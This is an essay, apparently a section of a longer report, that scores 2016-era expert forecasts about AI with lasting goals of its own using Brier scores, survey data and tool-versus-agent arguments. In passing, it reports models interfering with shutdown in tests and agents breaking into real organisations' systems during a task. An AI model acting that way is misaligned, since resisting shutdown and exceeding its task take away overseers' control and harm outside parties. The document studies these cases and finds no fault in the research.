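The table rates current systems on both readings of each part of the phrase "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". Two of the ratings are debatable. "Long-term" is partly met on both readings because the longest real runs described above lasted about a day, and plans spanning months occurred only in simulations. The strong reading of "self-sustaining" is partly met because some models have worked against a shutdown or a control, but mostly in tests designed to provoke this, and other models stopped or tried to stop.

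| Part | Evidence | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Coding agents revise their work when tests fail. Opus 4.7 attacked less often once it had signs that nobody had authorised it. | Met | Met |
| Long-term | Agents have worked for up to 34 hours on one task and run a business for a simulated year. | Partly met | Partly met |
| Self-sustaining | Agents work for many hours without human input. Some models interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. | Met | Partly met |
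| Intent | Models compare likely results in their written reasoning. No documented case involves a final goal that nobody supplied, and no agreed test shows whether a model really wants anything. | Met | Unmet |

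## Turning "not likely in the near future" into a score

By late 2026, AI agents matched some parts of the AI100 panel's description but not others. Scoring the panel's forecast also requires a probability and a deadline, and the panel hedged both. Readers can still learn something from hedges, and intelligence agencies have studied how much.

### What readers take hedges to mean

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Their reviewers put the chance of success at about 30%, but the written advice to President Kennedy gave this only as "a fair chance of success". The general responsible thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the landing failed.

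Writers can also misunderstand one another. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent described a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65%, which shook the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, whose figures ranged from 20% to 80%. They had worked on the draft together and approved it without noticing that they disagreed.

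Kent and a colleague responded with a table of standard meanings. They first tried eleven levels of probability, decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and cut the number to five. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Kent also told readers that "unlikely" meant a chance of about one in four. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that such definitions gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up trying to get everyone to use the table.

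In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to match expressions to percentages, to test how far people already agreed. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 20%, and about four in five people in each group answered between 10% and 30%. "Serious possibility" still had no agreed meaning. Policy officers tended to assign lower probabilities than analysts to the same words, so a reader may infer a lower probability than the writer intended.

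Wark also asked people how long "next few years" meant. Few thought it was impossible to define. About a third chose two to five years, slightly fewer chose two to four, and a fifth chose two to three.

### Scoring an intelligence office

Hedged forecasts can be accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by a Canadian government unit. The analysts had recorded a probability for each in internal drafts, and outside experts checked what happened. The average Brier score was 0.074. Giving the overall frequency of such events as the forecast every time would have scored 0.240. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases.

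Vague wording still made many forecasts unusable. Of 2,315 forecasts, the analysts had given no number to about 16%, because words such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise. A fifth of the rest had ambiguous outcomes, usually because nobody had defined the event precisely enough. That left 1,562 forecasts, about two-thirds of the total, with both a number and a clear outcome.

Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out the remaining forecasts had made the analysts look more accurate than they were. They counted an event that had partly happened as 0.75 instead of 1, one that had mostly not happened as 0.25 instead of 0, and an unknown outcome as 0.5. This raised the average score to 0.090. Treating "could" and "might" as 50% gave 0.097, which is still good.

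Their 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. Mandel and Barnes could translate the verbal probabilities in 2,013 of them into numbers, and these forecasts were also well calibrated. So verbal forecasts can be scored, at least when the writers use a known vocabulary, but the AI100 panel didn't publish one.

### Scoring the AI100 sentence

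Wark's survey supports reading "not likely" as about 20%, since "unlikely" is the closest expression it tested. A reader could also take it as 5%, because the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel used the sentence to explain why it had found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat. A 20% chance of machines with their own lasting goals would have been an odd reason for that conclusion.

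The Canadian results seem to support the lower figure. Those analysts were underconfident, and the correction that best fitted their record changed 25% to 10%. But Mandel and Barnes point out that Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found overconfidence, which would require the opposite correction. They also advise against applying one organisation's correction to another without first studying the second organisation's record, and the AI100 panel has almost no record to study.

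Three deadlines are reasonable for "near future". The first is 2021, five years after the panel's report and the year its successor reported. The second is 2026, ten years after it, and the third is 2030, the end of the period the panel studied.

Whether the event has happened also depends on what counts as a goal. On the weak readings of all four parts of the panel's phrase, it happened before the panel met, because the software that controls oil refineries already qualified. It has not happened on the strong readings, since no known machine has a final goal that nobody supplied. A mixed reading takes "goal", "long-term" and "self-sustaining" in the strong sense but requires only that the machine compare likely results before it acts.

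| Reading | By 2021 | By 2026 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on all four parts | Happened | Happened | Happened |
| Mixed | Did not happen | Partly happened | Open |
| Strong on all four parts | Did not happen | Did not happen | Open |

The next table gives the Brier score for each outcome, using Mandel and Barnes's values for partial ones. Lower is better.

| Outcome | "Not likely" as 20% | "Not likely" as 5% | Coin flip (50%) |
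|---|---|---|---|
| Did not happen (0) | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Mostly did not happen (0.25) | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Mostly happened (0.75) | 0.3025 | 0.49 | 0.0625 |
| Happened (1) | 0.64 | 0.9025 | 0.25 |

If the deadline is 2021, the panel's forecast scores well on any reading its members could have had in mind. But the forecast was easy, so the good score is weak evidence of skill.

With a deadline of 2026, the mixed reading requires a judgement about which value to assign. Some agents have worked against a shutdown or a control, mostly in tests, but nobody has shown one pursuing a single outcome through months of real time. I therefore think 0.25 is fairer than 0.75, and with that value the panel scores better than a coin flip whether "not likely" meant 20% or 5%. Someone who gives more weight to the agents that resisted control could choose 0.75, which would make the panel's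 score much worse than a coin flip's.

If "intent" means really wanting something, the strong reading protects the panel only because no agreed test could detect it.

The choice between 20% and 5% matters most if the event happens. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0375 better than one of 20% if the event doesn't happen, and 0.2625 worse if it does. The lower figure has the better expected score only if the true probability is below 12.5%, the midpoint between the two. Nobody can settle the score for the longest deadline until 2030 has passed.

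### Grades for the fourteen claims

Below, a claim is "open" if its deadline has not passed. It is "unscorable" if it lacks a deadline or clear terms and nothing has happened to settle it anyway.

| No. | Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AAAI: scepticism about an intelligence explosion | Unscorable | It has no date, and some members thought the term needed a better definition. |
| 2 | AAAI: scepticism about large-scale loss of control | Unscorable | It has no date, and the panel set no threshold for "large-scale". |
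| 3 | AAAI: malicious software might learn about its targets and act in secret | Unscorable | A claim that something "might one day" happen cannot fail. |
| 4 | AI100: no machine with lasting goals and intent exists | True | No machine known in 2016 met the mixed or strong reading. |
| 5 | AI100: such machines are not likely in the near future | Open | It was true to 2021 and is disputable in 2026. The longest deadline is 2030. |
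| 6 | AI100: no superhuman robots are coming, and they are probably impossible | Unscorable | Neither half has a date. Building such robots would refute the second half, but nothing could confirm it. |
| 7 | AI100: near-term AI is not likely to choose to harm people | True | There was no clear case by 2021. In the 2026 break-ins, people had told the agents to attack something, and harm to outsiders was a side effect. |
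| 8 | AI100: no general-purpose AI exists, and each application takes years | True | This described 2016 fairly. It stopped being true when one language model could do many jobs. |
| 9 | AI100: reinforcement learning will help AI act in the real world | True | Developers now use it to train agents that operate computers. |
| 10 | AI100: self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | False | Ten years later, most people in a typical North American city still travel in cars with human drivers. |
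| 11 | AI100: progress will come without sudden jumps in technique | Unscorable | Nobody defined a jump, and the panel allowed for sudden new applications. |
| 12 | National Science and Technology Council: human-level general AI is very unlikely within 20 years | Open | The deadline is October 2036. |
| 13 | Defense Science Board: machines may learn to define goals in the long term | Unscorable | "May" cannot fail. Agents already split tasks into smaller goals, but the board might have meant more than that. |
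| 14 | JASON: military autonomy is not even a small step towards machines that set their own goals | Unscorable | Today's agents grew out of language models, not drones, which favours JASON, but nobody defined a step. |

Half of the fourteen claims can't be scored, compared with about a third of the Canadian analysts' forecasts. The comparison is rough because the fourteen are a selection and some were not meant as forecasts. Two of the four true claims, numbers 4 and 8, described the world as it was in 2016, so they show no foresight.

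The AAAI panel set no deadline when it doubted in 2009 that an intelligence explosion would happen, so its forecast could still fail on any day and can never be finally confirmed. No explosion has happened in the seventeen years since, which may make this treatment of the panel seem too harsh, but marking the claim as true would be just as unfair. A scorer could give the panel credit for those years only by inventing a deadline.

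The third claim shows that an unscorable statement can still be useful. Horvitz and Selman paired their warning about malicious software with advice that a government could have followed without knowing the probability. Reassurance is less useful without a probability, because a reader deciding whether to do nothing needs to know how small the risk is.

### Cars, robots and software

The only false claim is about a physical machine, and the panel's hopes for cars went well beyond what it said would happen "soon". It expected self-driving vehicles to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete, and it cited an article predicting ten million of them on the road by 2020 as its source for their wide adoption by then. In 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, which is a real achievement but far from the change in city life that the panel described.

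If "near future" can extend to 2030 in the forecast about machine goals, "soon" should extend as far in the forecast about cars, which would then still be unresolved. The reason to call the car forecast false is that the panel itself pointed to 2020.

Evidence available in 2016 should have made the panel more cautious. The panel reported that Google's cars had driven 1.5 million miles. A month later, the National Science and Technology Council noted that American roads saw about one death for every 100 million miles driven, and called matching that record a "formidable challenge". Google's cars had covered about 1.5% of that distance, far too little to show that they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The council also explained that progress might be slow because a car must handle a great many situations that each appear only rarely in its training data.

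The panel was much more cautious about robots in the home. It noted that early hopes for them had mostly not been met, that robot vacuum cleaners worked only on flat floors while homes have steps, and that reliable hardware was expensive. It expected these problems to confine commercial robots to narrow jobs "for the foreseeable future". The robots most households buy in 2026 are still vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, so this forecast has held up well. The panel was a little optimistic in thinking that research on robot arms handling objects might reach homes around 2025. It also doubted that flying quadcopters would be a common way to travel by 2030, and that looks likely to prove correct.

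The panel most clearly underestimated software's ability to think. It predicted that people would concentrate on tasks that machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". AI models now reach gold-medal scores in the mathematical olympiad and write stories and songs on request.

Other forecasts about software were sound. The panel expected conversation with machines to become steadily more human-like, and AI tools to let amateurs compose music and make other high-quality media. Partly because strict rules govern medical judgements, it thought fully automated radiology was unlikely within fifteen years, and radiologists do still read scans.

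The idea that the panel expected too much of physical machines and too little of software therefore fits cars and reasoning, but not home robots or radiology. Machine goals are closer to reasoning, because an agent on a computer can plan and act without reliable motors or safe hardware. A panel that associated autonomy mainly with cars and robots could easily overlook an agent that needed only a keyboard and a web browser.

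### Signs to watch

The National Science and Technology Council's forecast about general AI was also hedged, but the council gave officials ways to notice if the forecast was going wrong. It advised a government subcommittee to track milestones, update the list of milestones as experts changed their minds, report regularly to senior officials and consider reporting to the public. It also wanted the government to watch progress abroad, and companies to tell the government when a milestone was likely to be reached soon.

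MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes President Obama making a similar argument in an interview with Wired. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence developing. He thought people might then see it coming over three or five decades.

Ten years later, two of the council's three milestones have largely been met. One was a single method for problems that had previously needed several, and language models now translate, write programs and answer questions about pictures. Another was transfer learning, and by 2023 a single chatbot could do every task in the council's example. The third, a robot that can do all routine housecleaning as well as a person, has not been met.

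An official who followed the council's advice would have had good reason to raise the probability of general AI long before 2036, though none of this makes the council's forecast false. The council never said how much more likely each milestone would make general AI, so it is unclear how much the official should have raised the probability. The AI100 panel named no comparable signs for machine goals, so an official who relied on its sentence would not have known whether to worry about an agent that worked for a day or about one that interfered with its own shutdown.

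The council also foresaw a weakness in its plan, warning that competition could make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor. The warning applies to dangerous behaviour as well as new abilities, since OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' misbehaviour in 2026.

### A forecast that could be scored

The panel could have published something like this in 2016:

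> At least one AI system will work towards a single outcome for 90 days in a row, without a person or a timer renewing the goal. During that time it will accept a loss in return for a gain at least 30 days later. When its operator then cancels the goal, it will carry on or restart the work in at least three of five trials. We give this a 1% chance by the end of 2021, 4% by the end of 2026 and 10% by the end of 2030. Our members' estimates for 2030 range from 2% to 30%. Three judges with no ties to AI developers will use the system's records to decide by majority vote whether this has happened.

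The probabilities are invented, but anyone could score them. No such system appeared by the end of 2021, so the first forecast would score 0.0001. If none appears by the end of 2026, the second will score 0.0016. The range of estimates would also show how much the members disagreed, which the published sentence did not.

This version leaves out "intent", which no test could settle. It also leaves out some cases that people worry about, such as a system that resisted its operator for three weeks and did great damage. A panel could address this by adding a separate forecast about resistance to shutdown, or a shorter version of the same test as an early sign.

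The difference between a 10% forecast and a 15% one hardly matters to the score. If the event never happens, 10% scores 0.01 and 15% scores 0.0225. Kent's poets would complain that nobody in 2016 could tell those two chances apart, and they would probably be right. The differences between 5%, 20% and 40% matter more, and "not likely" could mean any of the three.

Panel members might also worry that newspapers would quote a 10% estimate without its conditions. The Canadian analysts avoided this problem by keeping the numbers in their internal drafts and leaving them out of the finished reports. AI100 plans to publish for a century, so it could have kept its members' estimates private in 2016 and released them with the scores in 2030.

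## Whether other forecasters of the 2010s did better

The AI100 panel's mistakes count for less if everyone else made them too. The available comparisons are surveys of AI researchers, essays from the debate over whether machines would become agents, and forecasting tournaments. Only the essays are mainly about agency. The surveys and tournaments mostly cover general AI or progress on particular tasks, so they can show whether the panels were unusually cautious about AI, but not whether they were unusually wrong about goal-directedness.

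### Surveys about general AI

Müller and Bostrom asked when machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies, from 31% of the people they contacted. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Enthusiasts were overrepresented. Nearly two-thirds of the people they approached at a conference on general AI replied, and this group tended to give earlier dates.

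In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, asked a different group, Fellows of AAAI, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. The association elects Fellows for their contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them (41%) replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, six expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 said it would never arrive.

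The headline of Etzioni's article was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but he had asked them when they expected it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had ignored the main argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which was about what such a machine might do. AI Impacts notes that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". That answer covered both people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and feared it and people who expected it in 2500 and did not.

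The most useful survey for judging the AI100 panel took place in May and June 2016, while the panel was revising its report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) questioned authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies, a 21% response rate. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Other respondents, who were asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

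An occupation is made up of tasks, so the questions about tasks and occupations should have had similar answers, but the dates researchers gave were 77 years apart. This gap makes it hard to say whether they agreed with the White House council, which called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. On the question about occupations, researchers gave a 10% chance within 20 years, which fits the council's words fairly well. On the question about tasks, they gave a 10% chance within nine years, so their figure for 20 years must have been higher than 10%.

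Forecasts also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

Later surveys included similar questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from late 2019, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two more in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

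| Survey | Year | Replies | What machines would be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 524 | Every or almost every task that people can do | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
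| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |

The date given by survey respondents hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward thirteen years in about fourteen months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Like the panels, the respondents had not foreseen the change. Their answers also remained sensitive to wording. In 2023, those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50% gave one 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

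A few of the questions touched on goals and control. In 2016 Grace and colleagues showed respondents an argument by Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 39% thought the problem it raised was important or among the most important in the field, but 63% thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems. The AI100 panel's calm about the near future was therefore quite typical. So was the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, since half of the 2016 respondents thought the argument for one was probably wrong. But 29% thought it was probably right, and the phrase "overall skepticism" would not have revealed a minority of that size.

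By 2023 the share who considered Russell's problem very important, or among the most important, had risen to 54%. Grace and colleagues also asked that year about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. That trait is related to machine goals, but nobody can score the forecast until 2043.

### How the dated milestones turned out

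The 2016 respondents also estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, and between 24 and 52 people considered each one. The table shows seven whose outcomes are fairly clear.

| Milestone | Replies | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019. |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 30 | 2022 | No robot could do this by 2022. |
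| Write simple, readable Python code, for example to sort a list | 36 | 2024 | Language models could do this by 2021. |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robotic hardware | 35 | 2024 | No robot could do this by 2024. |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 42 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023. |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths contest | 45 | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper. The best human score was 90. |
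| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which ones to prove | 31 | 2059 | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, though people had posed them. |

The respondents made the same kind of mistake as the AI100 panel, expecting too much of robots and too little of software that reasons. They missed the Putnam date by about 25 years. The seven milestones show that the panel's low opinion of machine reasoning was common among researchers in 2016, but because they were picked for their clear outcomes, they can't show whether the group was well calibrated.

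Researchers didn't correct this quickly. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across surveys and found that the expected dates for 15 of them had moved later since 2016. Part of the shift may come from the questionnaire, which kept every old task whether or not AI could already do it, since asking people how many years remain encourages an answer above zero.

The same excuse does not apply to a later miss. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven.

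### The argument about tools and agents

A separate debate addressed whether people would build machines that act, a question survey researchers mostly left out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a 2012 critique of the organisation now called MIRI, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that its researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it works out the best route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive the car.

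Karnofsky expected very powerful AI to work like Google Maps, with no "wants" of its own. It would calculate which action best served some aim, then show the user the result, its likely effects and the alternatives. He had heard the objection that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such developers would be ignoring the conventional wisdom that it was extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world without being very sure it would be helpful.

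He was right about the order of events, since the first widely used language models gave advice. But the conventional wisdom proved much weaker than he had assumed. Auto-GPT turned a language model into an agent by adding little more than a loop that carried out its suggestions, and companies then sold agents as ordinary products even though the agents still failed at many tasks.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, came closest to predicting this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen argued that agents would have a commercial advantage because a person who has to approve every step slows a system down. A trading program that waits for permission, for example, will lose money to one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents would become better at thinking, because an agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem,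 and reinforcement learning can improve all of these choices. A tool that learns passively from whatever data it receives would therefore fall behind even at making predictions.

The commercial argument has predicted what developers build well, but what customers use less well, since most organisations had barely deployed agents by 2026. The argument about learning has a mixed record. GPT-4 gained most of its knowledge by predicting text, the passive kind of learning that Branwen expected to do worse. Developers later used reinforcement learning to teach such models to reason at length and use tools. Todd lists text prediction and reinforcement learning among four drivers of recent progress, along with giving models more computing power while they answer and building better software around them so that they can act.

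Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, defended a view closer to Karnofsky's in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people want AI to provide services, such as translating a text or designing a bridge. A system can do each job within limits on time and resources, then stop. Other services can automate the research that improves AI, so even very fast progress doesn't require a single machine that improves itself. The AI100 panel could have used an argument like this, because it explains how machines could become far more capable than people without long-term goals.

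Companies do sell AI largely as a service for limited jobs, and people still set the priorities for OpenAI's automated research intern. But Drexler expected general ability to come from a growing collection of specialised systems, and one language model now does many of the jobs he would have divided among them. Giving AI a narrow task has also been a poor way to limit its effects. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations while trying to retrieve one piece of text.

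The pessimists of the time also expected something different from today's agents, mostly a machine with one fixed goal. Bostrom's best-known example, in *Superintelligence*, is a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, at everyone's expense. Its goal would be self-sustaining because it would be built into the machine and every plan would serve it. A language-model agent receives a new goal in writing with each conversation, usually from a user, and may lose track of it as the text grows longer. The pessimists were right, however, that capable systems might resist being switched off, and some models have interfered with shutdowns in tests.

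None of these writers gave a date and a probability for the arrival of agents, so their forecasts can't be given Brier scores. But they explained how they expected things to happen, so a reader in 2026 can see which steps failed, which isn't possible with the AI100 panel's sentence about goals. Branwen did better than the panel on the narrower question of whether companies would build software that acts for people. His essay did not settle whether such software would have self-sustaining goals, and the question remains open now that agents exist.

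### Tournaments

The most thoroughly scored forecasts about AI come from after the 2010s. In 2022 a tournament gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who had seen several more years of progress than the panels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. The AI results it describes cover three language-model benchmarks and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none is about machine goals.

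AI progressed faster on all four than most participants had expected. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the olympiad, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would make the combination about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But the same general progress contributed to all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than that.

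The experts' greater optimism about AI may not be evidence of better judgement. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where progress was disappointing. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

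Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a good score on benchmarks is little help in deciding whom to trust on loss of control.

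The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has a way to score forecasts about terms that have no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert forecast that general AI will arrive by 2050, with arrival defined as the point when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists. AI100 could likewise have asked its members to predict when most of a future panel would say that a machine had goals.

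This method can confuse even the people who run it. Predicting that 30% of a panel will choose a description of the future is not the same as giving that future a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the results in *Introducing LEAP* after critics found that it had presented a question of this type incorrectly.

### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and included its forecasts in the October 2026 review, which found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The item closest to agency was METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within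 six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. One reason for misses like this was uncertainty over whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Another was a habit of thinking in percentage points. If a model's benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months expects 8% a year later, but the score will be 16% if it keeps doubling.

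Forecasters did much better on the economy. Most, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or national output by now, and there has been none. So the review doesn't support a general rule that the boldest AI forecast is the best.

The AI100 panel has some excuse for misjudging the pace of progress, since people with nine more years of evidence made the same mistake in 2025.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

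With enough forecasters, some will be right about AI by chance. If 200 writers each answered five yes-or-no questions about its future by tossing a coin, about six would get all five right. Branwen's essay deserves more credit than a lucky guess, because some of its reasons turned out to be sound. But people still read it partly because agents arrived, and an equally careful essay that argued for a different future would have few readers now.

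Company leaders benefit from a similar effect in Todd's review. They were among the most optimistic forecasters during eighteen months of rapid progress, so they would have scored well even without special knowledge. It was still possible to be too optimistic about those months, since Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than in their own *AI 2027* scenario.

A fairer test would choose the forecasters before looking at the results. The 352 researchers who answered in the spring of 2016 are a suitable group, because they gave probabilities and nobody picked them for being right. Grace and colleagues expected their milestones for the following decade, which ended in June 2026, to show how reliable individual experts were.

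## Which past record the panels reasoned from

The researchers surveyed in 2016 and the AI100 panel had the same history available, but it supported more than one starting estimate. People had tried and failed for sixty years to build a machine with general intelligence, while the methods that were then succeeding had been in wide use for about four years. A forecaster would start with a low probability of dramatic change when reasoning from the full sixty years, but a much higher one when reasoning from the last four.

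The White House council explicitly relied on the long record when it doubted that general AI was close. The AI100 panel gave no reasons for its sentence about goals, so we can only guess which record it had in mind. The 2009 AAAI panel had evidence of both kinds, since Horvitz and Selman reported that research had progressed disappointingly slowly but that AI was entering real applications faster. The panel's scepticism fits the slow research better than the faster adoption.

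### Promises that came late

Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* traced the best-known early predictions to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be designing better machines, and transforming science, by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

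But people often exaggerate this record. Simon's most famous prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got at least one basic fact wrong, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50, which could still have proved right as of 2016.

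Muehlhauser also found that most of the hype came between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to one narrow job, and in 1984 senior researchers warned colleagues that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter". So the "decades of broken promises" were more like seventeen years of promises from a fairly small group, followed by a long period of caution.

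*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known statistical study of such predictions. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year. The experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference. Research on expert judgement would suggest this result, because experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and predicting human-level AI offers neither repetition nor quick feedback.

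AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A prediction made in 2000 that AI would arrive within ten years had failed by 2012, but one that allowed thirty years had not. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the rest, even if forecasters never change their habits. The two groups looked the same, so earlier and later forecasters must have differed somehow. AI Impacts then directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them very similar, which suggests that forecasters were not learning much from events. The six predictions from before 1980 were all unusually optimistic.

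This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will arrive in 20 years, but a much weaker reason to be sure that it won't. Armstrong and Sotala recommended greater uncertainty about any date for AI, which means giving some probability to early dates as well as late ones. The sixty years of promises were also about general intelligence, not machines with lasting goals of their own, so a panel that used this record for its sentence about goals was applying it to a different question.

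### Two ways to count the years

A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns a run of failures into a probability. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance of happening each year and that, before any evidence comes in, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *N* years without the event, the chance of one more year without it is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). For the next *n* years the fractions multiply, and most of the terms cancel:

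(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) × (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 3) × … × (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1) = (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *n* + 1).

The chance that the event happens at least once is whatever remains, *n*/(*N* + *n* + 1).

The rule needs a starting year, which could be 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, or 2012, when a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The table shows the chance, as of 2016, that a machine with lasting goals would appear by each of the three deadlines used earlier. The table assumes no such machine existed in 2016, so it does not apply to the weakest reading of the panel's phrase, which refinery software already satisfied.

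| Count from | Years without success (*N*) | By 2021 | By 2026 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 60 | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| 2012 | 4 | 50% | 67% | 74% |

A forecaster could honestly have written "not likely" for all three deadlines based on the record since 1956, but for none of them based on the record since 2012.

Neither starting year is correct. Counting from 1956 treats a year of work on 1950s computers as equal to a year of work in 2015, when far more people had far better machines. Suppose research effort had doubled every ten years (an invented rate). The decade after 2016 would then contain about as much effort as the previous sixty years, and counting effort instead of years would put the chance by 2026 near 50%.

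Counting from 2012 has the opposite problem, because any boom can be used as a new starting point. In 1984 an enthusiast could have counted from the first commercial expert systems, around 1980, which also gives four years without success. The rule would have given the same 67% chance of success within ten years, and that would have been a bad forecast. The rule gives high probabilities after a short wait, whatever the event is. With no years of evidence, it puts the chance of success in the first year at 50%.

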